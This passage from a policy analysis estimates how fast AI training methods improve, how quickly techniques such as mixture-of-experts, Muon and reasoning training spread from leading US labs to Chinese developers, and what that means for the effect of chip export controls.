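The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now make up the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress fell, though scale remained the largest factor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. This weakens the claim that the leader needs the largest training run more than the claim that it needs the most compute overall, because OpenAI still had a great deal of compute for experiments and for running the model, which the regression does not count.

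The study gives reasonable grounds to think a developer with far less compute will struggle to lead, but it provides much less evidence about how far behind that developer must be.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The threefold yearly gain in the worked examples so far comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training text, and let the contribution of each parameter and each word grow over time. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it excludes gains from later stages, including the reinforcement learning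 behind reasoning models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability is

C = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. These gave an average k of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

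The result of this calculation depends on k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Other estimation methods in the same paper give central estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold.

More data wouldn't remove all of the uncertainty, because developers don't choose their compute at random, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most compute, a regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimated gain from better methods is too low. If the best methods belong to laboratories with little compute, the estimate is too high. Both patterns are likely, since OpenAI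 and Google have a lot of compute and use it well, while a shortage of chips pushes DeepSeek to be efficient. Mertens and colleagues face the same problem, because developer effects control only for differences between companies that stay constant over time.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that reviews these estimates, puts the efficiency gain at about tenfold a year once later training stages are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks better training data probably explains most of the gain. Techniques that save more compute in larger runs may explain some of the rest, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested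 this possibility by experiment.

If data is behind most of the gain, a trailing developer may get more from distilling a rival's models than from reading its papers.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fits a line through them. Repeating this for different scores between 2023 and 2025 gives a median fall in compute of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. MIRI's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2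 to 200.

This measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the capability the leader gains from better methods at its own level of compute. Catch-up is probably faster, for several reasons. Once a strong model exists, developers can distil it into smaller ones. Rivals know that the result is possible, and they often know something about how the leader achieved it. The first model to reach a score may also have used far more compute than necessary, because its developer was in a hurry or didn't yet know what mattered. And the model that reaches each score with the least compute is the best result from dozens of developers, while the frontier depends on what a few can do with very large runs.

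The MIT data show the same pattern. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell fifty-fold during the study, several times the 7.5-fold efficiency gain that developers shared. With small developers included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold.

The catch-up figure is sensitive to outliers. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the estimates for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest estimate comes from a trend line that starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute about a week later, too soon for new discoveries to explain the difference. One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When MIRI removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold a year and the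 median stayed at 16-fold.

A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Alibaba, a Chinese developer, released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with roughly a tenth of the compute, yet the newer model scores higher. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year in the training compute needed to reach a given score. But part of the gain comes from the newer model being a reasoning model that writes much longer answers, so it costs more to run. Later models may also do better partly because developers tune them to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing results on benchmarks that leading developers report with results on ones they don't. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by about two months' worth of progress, but the difference could have been chance.

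The frontier rate is the right one for the gap formula, because g is the leader's own rate of improvement. The catch-up rate includes what followers gain by learning from the leader's model, so using it as g would count a benefit to the trailing developer as part of its disadvantage.

The catch-up rate can also be used to estimate how long a developer with a fixed amount of compute must wait before it can match a particular model. If that model's training run used ten times as much compute as the developer has, the compute required must fall tenfold, which takes about 25 months at a threefold yearly rate, ten months at 16-fold and less than seven at 60-fold. These estimates are somewhat optimistic for any one laboratory, because the rate describes whichever developer is most efficient at the time. But that developer is sometimes Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, used less compute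 than any earlier model in MIRI's data with the same score.

### A six-month lag at different rates

The table applies each estimate to a laboratory that has a tenth of the leader's compute and a six-month diffusion lag, and then receives five times as many chips. As before, the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year. The last two rows use catch-up rates to show how much using the wrong rate would change the results.

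| Yearly gain | Source | Gap before | Compute's share of that gap | Gap after | Months made up | Months still behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 17 | 81% | 3.5 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 24 | 72% | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 32 | 67% | 6.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 40 | 62% | 8 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 77 | 53% | 15 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

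If training methods improve faster each year, a six-month delay in adopting them accounts for more of the gap, and compute accounts for less. Additional chips also make up for fewer months of the lag, because the leading developer is progressing faster.

The laboratory's lag in time hardly changes. After the delivery, its training runs are half the size of the leader's. Six months earlier, the leader's runs were slightly smaller than that, and the leader was using the methods the trailing laboratory has now. The trailing laboratory is therefore slightly ahead of where the leader was six months ago, however fast methods are improving.

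As in the threefold case, the diffusion lag matters far more. With a sixfold yearly gain, the same delivery would leave a lab about four months behind if its methods were three months old, and almost nine months behind if they were a year old.

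## What controlled training experiments show

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single technique, whereas comparing the scores of two companies' released models can't, because those models differ in dozens of ways. Researchers train small models that are identical except for one technique, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model with the technique needs 10¹⁵ FLOP and the model without it needs 3 × 10¹⁵, the gain is threefold. Researchers can also train more pairs at larger sizes to see whether the gain stays threefold or grows with compute.

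### The Transformer's growing advantage

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) of similar size. An LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-length summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly, and in training it processes all the tokens of a passage at once.

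To reach a loss of 5.3, at which a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 0.5%, the LSTMs needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformers. (An appendix gives 7.9 for the same comparison.) To reach a loss of 4.4, or a probability of about 1.2%, they needed 26 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest falls as compute grows, and it is 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM's handicap is therefore proportional to its compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in its compute nearly doubles the handicap.

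Other techniques gave smaller gains. The researchers replaced individual components in a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function, the formula that transforms numbers inside each layer, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding each token's position made it 1.44 times as efficient. They also compared two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters. Training with AdamW was 1.87 times as efficient as with the older SGD, and this advantage hardly changed with model size.

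The gains from single components also overlapped. Based on the separate results, the modern Transformer should have been 3.4 times as efficient as a "retro" version with four older components, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The two versions improved with compute at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. If that small difference persisted in runs a million times larger, it would multiply the modern version's efficiency advantage by about 1.8.

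The effect of how developers divide compute between model size and training text also depended on scale. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. According to a formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the newer rule saves less than a fifth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, so a laboratory that compared the rules at that scale would have seen little reason to switch. By the same formula, the newer rule needs only about a seventh of the compute to match a run of 10²³ FLOP under the old rule, and about an eighteenth to match one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

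The researchers estimate a total gain over LSTMs of 21,400-fold for a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they take as the frontier in 2025. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of this gain on a log scale. Everything else they counted contributes a combined factor of about 2.5.

### The yearly gain once everyone has the Transformer

The measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare against. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, while its advantage over a basic Transformer wouldn't grow.

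This means the gap formula, R × g^L, exaggerates the disadvantage of using last year's methods. Its threefold yearly gain comes from a study of models from 2012 to 2023, so it includes the Transformer's growing advantage over earlier architectures. Chinese laboratories also train Transformers and get the same benefit when their runs grow, but the formula includes that benefit in the gap.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the MIT experiments, finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size are held fixed. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and a one-year diffusion lag would face a gap of 16 instead of 30, and compute would account for 83% of it instead of 68%. Chips that increased the laboratory's compute fivefold would reduce the gap to 3.2 instead of 6. The true gap is probably larger than this rate implies,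 because the rate excludes what the leaders have learned about choosing and making better data.

### What a missing technique costs after a delivery

The table shows the effect of giving the same laboratory, which has a tenth of the leader's compute, enough chips for runs five times larger. The gain in the last row grows according to the exponents from the LSTM comparison.

| The laboratory's methods | Gap in effective compute before | Gap after |
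|---|---|---|
| It knows everything the leader knows | 10 | 2 |
| It lacks a technique worth a factor of 10 at every scale | 100 | 20 |
| It lacks a technique worth a factor of 10 now and more in larger runs | 100 | 31 |

Without the technique in the last row, the laboratory loses a factor of 10 before the chips arrive and almost 16 afterward. The chips therefore narrow the gap by a factor of 3.2 instead of 5, and make up about five months instead of seven. An estimate of the laboratory's technical deficit based on its current, smaller runs would be too low.

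However, every leading Chinese developer has the Transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017, and the Chinchilla rule. The two largest scale-dependent gains in the MIT study have therefore spread completely. The last row applies only if the leaders have since found other such gains and kept them secret.

There may be more such gains than the MIT experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the mixture-of-experts design, used in models such as DeepSeek-V3, gives a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes this. It cites two later studies, one of which estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Since DeepSeek uses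 the design, this gain has reached China as well.

Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of a hidden deficit. A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward it, and small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. Forethought thinks the gains from this training probably grow with scale, but concedes that nobody has measured them well enough to show it. If they grow, a laboratory with a poor reinforcement-learning recipe would lose more from that recipe after receiving more chips.

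The handicap from missing a technique also becomes easier to notice as it grows. Forethought points out that at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference. A chip delivery could therefore increase the handicap at first and then help the laboratory find the missing technique, if someone there thinks to try it.

Some gains shrink in larger runs. According to a paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor training text helps when compute is scarce, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A laboratory that tuned its methods for small runs could lose some of its efficiency in larger ones.

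### Techniques that help with little compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted seven techniques into two classes. Compute-dependent techniques bring most of their benefit in large training runs, while compute-independent ones help at any scale. The University of Chicago researchers estimated each technique's gain from published results, then tested five of the techniques on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

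| Technique | Class | Gain estimated from publications | Measured gain, 50M model | Measured gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (uses less memory when the model writes) | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
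| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data around the chip) | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention scores about 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it cut training time by 22% in the smaller model and 34% in the larger one.

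The two compute-dependent techniques did better in the larger model, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the three supposedly independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiments can't show whether this decline would continue, because they covered only two sizes and stopped training at 50,000 steps, when a full run takes about 600,000. The reported gains for sparse and multi-query attention in the larger model are also inconsistent with their losses. Both techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the study's own definition their gains should be at least 1. Correcting this would strengthen the case that they work better at scale.

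Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls can slow AI progress in the countries they target but can't stop it. A developer with few chips can still discover and use techniques that work at small scale, though it will struggle to test and refine the compute-dependent ones, which produce the largest gains.

This is a reasonable conclusion about whether a restricted developer keeps improving, but it doesn't show that the developer catches up, because the leaders can use the same techniques. Sanderson and colleagues add that laboratories with the most compute may even be the best at discovering techniques that need little compute.

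### From small models to frontier models

The largest runs in the MIT experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to about a million times that scale. Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in an extrapolation that long. When they varied the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of total progress by 2023 ranged from about 500-fold to about 36,000-fold. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the progress in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of total progress.

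The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned each design. Older work on LSTMs recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Training one small LSTM without dropout reduced its loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers at large scale and much less time on LSTMs, so some of the LSTM's growing disadvantage may come from poor settings.

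Neither study tested better training data or reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models gave a gain equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute, far more than the gain from any single component in their own Transformer tests. If the leaders' secret advantage lies mainly in data and reinforcement learning, experiments that measure the loss of small pre-trained models can't detect it.

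### The compute needed to find and adopt techniques

AI companies face the same problem of scale when they choose their own methods. In an interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and take those that still work into larger experiments before adding them to the final recipe.

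Final training runs take only a minority of research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu. For the two Chinese companies, Epoch AI compared the research spending they disclosed in January 2026, when they prepared to sell shares to the public, with estimates of what their published models cost to train. The evidence for OpenAI covers 2024 and comes from media reports, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. OpenAI also used research compute for scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

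It is less clear how much compute a discovery needs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson summed up the Chicago study by writing that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. The Transformer is a counterexample. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and each model was trained on one machine with eight chips. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale but was already visible in small models. The Chinchilla rule fits Josephson's claim better, because it makes little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP.

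Cheaper hardware explains only part of the growth Barnett found in the compute used to develop new techniques. The computing speed of the hardware researchers used grew about 2.1-fold a year, while the speed a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the experiments for a typical innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took to train.

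Other techniques need many chips for only a short time. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, but the test used a negligible number of operations. A Chinese company could rent that much capacity for a few days.

A laboratory that copies a technique can skip most of the ideas that failed, but it still has to check that the technique works at the size of its next model. If the technique's effect depends on scale, a small test may give the wrong result.

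### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

A shortage of chips might produce better methods. Barnett expects researchers with little compute to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for techniques that suit small training runs. DeepSeek is the usual example. It trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on the weakened H800, while Meta used 30.8 million on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well as V3 or worse. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3 came from DeepSeek, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

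The comparison with Llama doesn't show that scarcity was the cause. V3 came out five months later and used a mixture-of-experts design, which saves compute for any developer that adopts it.

Epoch AI thinks the leading developers are better placed to invent new techniques, partly because of their record. Modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

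The list of inventions is weak evidence about the effect of export controls, because the Transformer and the first scaling laws appeared before the controls began in 2022. A better argument that compute scarcity hurts research is that it limits which techniques a laboratory can test. Researchers limited to small runs will tend to choose methods that work well in small runs, and the experiments on data filtering and position encoding suggest that some of these methods' gains fade as models grow. They will also tend to miss methods like the Chinchilla rule, whose gains appear only in large runs.

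If efficient methods remained effective at scale, they would still make a chip delivery more useful, because DeepSeek could keep its compute savings when it got more chips.

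## How long particular techniques took to spread

The dates when laboratories first used a technique measure the diffusion lag more directly than benchmark scores do. Chinese developers have adopted several recently published techniques within about a year. OpenAI kept its method of training reasoning models secret, and DeepSeek took between three and fourteen months to match it, depending on which dates are compared.

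### Six techniques and their dates

Four of the six techniques in the table went into DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Technique | Published or withheld | First known use | First public description | Use by a restricted developer | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Published | Google, January 2017 | January 2017 | DeepSeekMoE, January 2024; DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Same performance with about 40% of the computation |
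| Training with 8-bit numbers | Published | By 2023, in smaller models | By 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Faster training and less memory (no overall figure) |
| Multi-token prediction | Published | 2024 | 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Better benchmark results (no overall figure) |
| Multi-head latent attention | Published | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | 2024 | DeepSeek's own invention | Less memory when the model writes |
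| Muon optimiser | Published | 2024, in small models | 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | Same performance with about 52% of the computation |
| Reasoning through reinforcement learning | Withheld | OpenAI, by November 2023 | Outline in September 2024, details in January 2025 | DeepSeek, by December 2024 | Equivalent to about ten times the pre-training compute |

Other restricted developers may have used some of these techniques earlier, so the lags in the table are upper limits. The gains are the developers' own claims, except for the tenfold figure, which is an outside estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

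Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one, so it learns more from each passage. DeepSeek took the idea from a paper published earlier in 2024, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). The review also reports that the extra predictions lengthen training, and that DeepSeek's tests of the technique did not account for the added time.

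DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which lets a chip do more operations per second and hold more in memory. The company claims to be the first to show this works in an extremely large model. A leading laboratory may have done the same earlier without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek was behind or ahead.

### Mixture of experts, from Google to DeepSeek

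An ordinary language model uses all its parameters on every token, so doubling the parameters doubles the arithmetic. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google avoided this by replacing part of the model with a mixture-of-experts layer. The layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating network that scores every expert for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. The other experts do no work on that token, so they let the model store more without a matching increase in arithmetic.

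In one test, every model did about eight million multiplications and additions per word. A model that chose four experts out of 4,096 had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, than ordinary models. Another model beat the best published result with 6% of the arithmetic. The saving in chip time was smaller, partly because the new model's chips did fewer operations per second. It trained for 15 hours on 16 chips, about an eighth of the chip-hours of the earlier model, which trained for 59 hours on 32.

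The mixture-of-experts technique is also hard to use well. The gating network tends to send most tokens to the same few experts, which then learn faster and receive even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues countered this by adding a penalty for uneven use. The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens must travel between them over a network far slower than the chips' arithmetic. A developer that has read the paper still needs engineers who can solve these problems on its own cluster.

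Seven years later, *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) improved on GShard, one of Google's later designs, by splitting each expert into smaller ones and using more of them at a time. Picking eight of 64 quarter-sized experts takes the same amount of computation as picking two of 16 full-sized ones, but allows 4.4 billion possible combinations instead of 120. The design also keeps some experts permanently active to store knowledge that is useful for most tokens.

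DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model matched its ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. Both models trained on the same two trillion tokens, so better data can't explain the saving. In a preliminary test with 145 billion parameters, the design matched an ordinary 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation, and perhaps as little as 18.2%. The gain grew from 2.5-fold to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, which agrees with other evidence that mixture-of-experts models save more at larger scale.

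V3 used the same design but balanced the experts differently, because a strong penalty for uneven use makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias that affects only how often the model selects it. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

Counting from the 2017 paper, mixture-of-experts took seven years to reach DeepSeek. That lag is a poor measure of how fast the company learns, because DeepSeek has existed only since 2023. Google's early models with experts were LSTMs, and the first large Transformers with experts appeared around 2021. Counting from then, the lag would be about three years. The method was public throughout that time. The gap formula should start from the date when the leaders' best models began to use the method, which closed laboratories don't always disclose.

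### Muon, from small models to Kimi K2

AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each of a model's parameters separately. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead treats a layer's parameters as a single matrix.

At each step, Muon combines the latest gradients, which are the directions that would reduce the model's error, into a matrix M. Every matrix has a decomposition:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V contain a set of directions, and Σ contains the strength of the change in each one. A few directions usually dominate. Muon drops the strengths and changes the parameters by UVᵀ, so the model learns in all directions at the same rate. Finding U and V exactly would take too long, but five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate UVᵀ well. With Muon, the model needs less text, and so less computation, to reach a given loss.

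Jordan and colleagues claim that models trained with Muon learn over 30% more from the same text. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI software library, Muon was faster than AdamW by 35% when training a very small model and by about 25% when training a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Those figures suggest that the gain may shrink in larger models, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot found that it did. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, identified two causes. Some parameters kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer represent them accurately. The size of Muon's changes also depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change is 1/√max(A, B), so parameters in large matrices hardly moved while those in small ones moved too far. Moonshot corrected both faults with a new rule for updating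 a matrix W:

new W = W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × UVᵀ + λW)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λW is the weight decay term, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's shape, and the factor of 0.2 makes the changes about as large as AdamW's. A laboratory can therefore keep the settings it has already tuned for AdamW, which saves many experiments.

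Moonshot tested adding weight decay to Muon on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay ended with a lower loss than either the original or AdamW. In further experiments, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same performance. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. The training used roughly 10²³ FLOP, or a fortieth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Moonshot later used a variant of Muon to train its much larger Kimi K2, and Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.

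*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* appeared on 24 February 2025, so Muon took at most fourteen months from its release to reach a large model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. Moonshot may not have been behind other developers, because none had publicly shown that Muon worked in large models. Moonshot also modified the technique, since the existing version would have given it little benefit at scale.

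The claim that Muon halves the computation comes from the company that uses it, and later tests only partly support it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimisers on two mixture-of-experts models, one of them from Nvidia's Nemotron family, in runs of about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW, and its advantage grew with more text per step. But it worked less well than AdamW on one type of layer, and a laboratory with a different architecture would have to find such exceptions for itself.

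### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that o1 did better with more time to think, but it kept the training details secret. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a detailed account of its training. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US AI policy from early 2025, puts the interval at four months.

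That interval excludes the time when only OpenAI knew about the technique. In *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck traces o1 to an OpenAI project named Q*, which existed by November 2023. He says OpenAI kept o1's abilities secret for ten months.

The end of the interval is uncertain too. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2024 report on V3 that it had trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from the R1 series. DeepSeek therefore had a working reasoning model at least a month before it released one.

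| Start | Lag to December 2024, when DeepSeek had an R1-series model | Lag to January 2025, when it released R1 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023: Q* existed at OpenAI | 13 months | 14 months |
| September 2024: OpenAI released o1 | 3 months | 4 months |

The diffusion lag starts when the leader first uses a technique, which favours the longer intervals. But Q* in 2023 was probably an early result rather than a finished method, and OpenAI's public models did not benefit from it until o1. The true lag probably lies between the shortest and longest intervals.

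The estimated gap depends heavily on which lag is treated as typical. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of the leader's compute and the leader's efficiency triples every year. If the laboratory typically adopted all techniques four months late, the leader would have about 14 times its effective compute, and the difference in compute would account for 86% of the gap. With a typical lag of fourteen months, the leader would have 36 times as much, and compute's share would be 64%. If new chips then multiplied the laboratory's compute by five, it would be less than five months behind the leader in the first case and almost nine months behind in the second.

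Reasoning also shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes that efficiency improves smoothly. If the technique is worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute, DeepSeek made up a tenfold disadvantage within a few months of seeing o1. A calculation of what extra chips would have achieved would have needed to include that disadvantage in October 2024 but not in January 2025.

DeepSeek could move quickly because the technique builds on a model it already had. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is most of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1, so the reasoning training probably needed little compute by comparison. Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training added little. Developers usually can't adopt a new optimiser or architecture until their next full training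 run. The main stage of V3's training run took almost two months on 2,048 chips.

OpenAI's American rivals may have been faster still. Epoch AI heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. That figure can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's three or four months, because a small demonstration is much easier to produce than a finished product. If the rumour is true, Anthropic had mainly lacked the knowledge that the method worked.

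### The partial reconstruction of AlphaFold 2

A small academic team had already rebuilt another unpublished AI system, AlphaFold 2 from Google's DeepMind, from an outline. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release and before DeepMind had published its method.

The RoseTTAFold team knew roughly how AlphaFold 2 worked. It compared a protein with related ones, used attention to find patterns among them, and predicted the protein's shape, all in a single trained system. They didn't know the exact architecture, loss function or training methods, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

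RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it, scoring 80.3% against 90.2% for predicted structures on a standard set of test proteins, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. It also used about half as much compute (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹), so some of the shortfall may come from the smaller training run rather than from missing techniques. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient of the two, which would mean that the unpublished details improved efficiency.

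A comparison with R1 suggests that a capable team can largely reproduce a secret method within months if it has an outline of the method and proof that it works. But both cases are famous successes, and teams that fail have less reason to publish, so the usual result is probably worse.

### Techniques that spread from China

Until recently, nearly all the important techniques spread from American companies and DeepMind in London. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) listed the innovations behind large language models and checked which ones the ten largest publicly documented models used. Innovations from Google, not counting DeepMind, appeared most often, about three times as often as OpenAI's. Meta and DeepMind came next. Chinese companies such as Tencent and Huawei published many papers, but other researchers cited them less. The study ends in June 2023, before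 DeepSeek and Moonshot published the techniques in the table.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is the best-known Chinese addition since then. A Transformer normally stores two long lists of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token. DeepSeek's version stores one much shorter list, from which it reconstructs the keys and values, and a small extra key that records the token's position. DeepSeek reports that models perform about as well with this compressed record as with the full one.

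Moonlight has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, according to FriendliAI's *Moonlight 16B A3B*, a copy of the model's description. It therefore uses the technique, which spread from one Chinese company to another. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), by outside researchers, proposes a way to fit the technique to other Transformer models. This doesn't establish that any leading American laboratory uses it, though a laboratory that keeps its architecture secret could do so without anyone outside knowing.

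There is better evidence that Moonshot's work on Muon reached the United States. Two months after Moonshot's paper, *Dion* (2025) examined whether Moonshot's version of Muon would still be practical for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B. *Dion* points out that Moonshot's software makes many chips repeat the same calculation, so Muon would add more to the computation than the 0.5% expected in theory.

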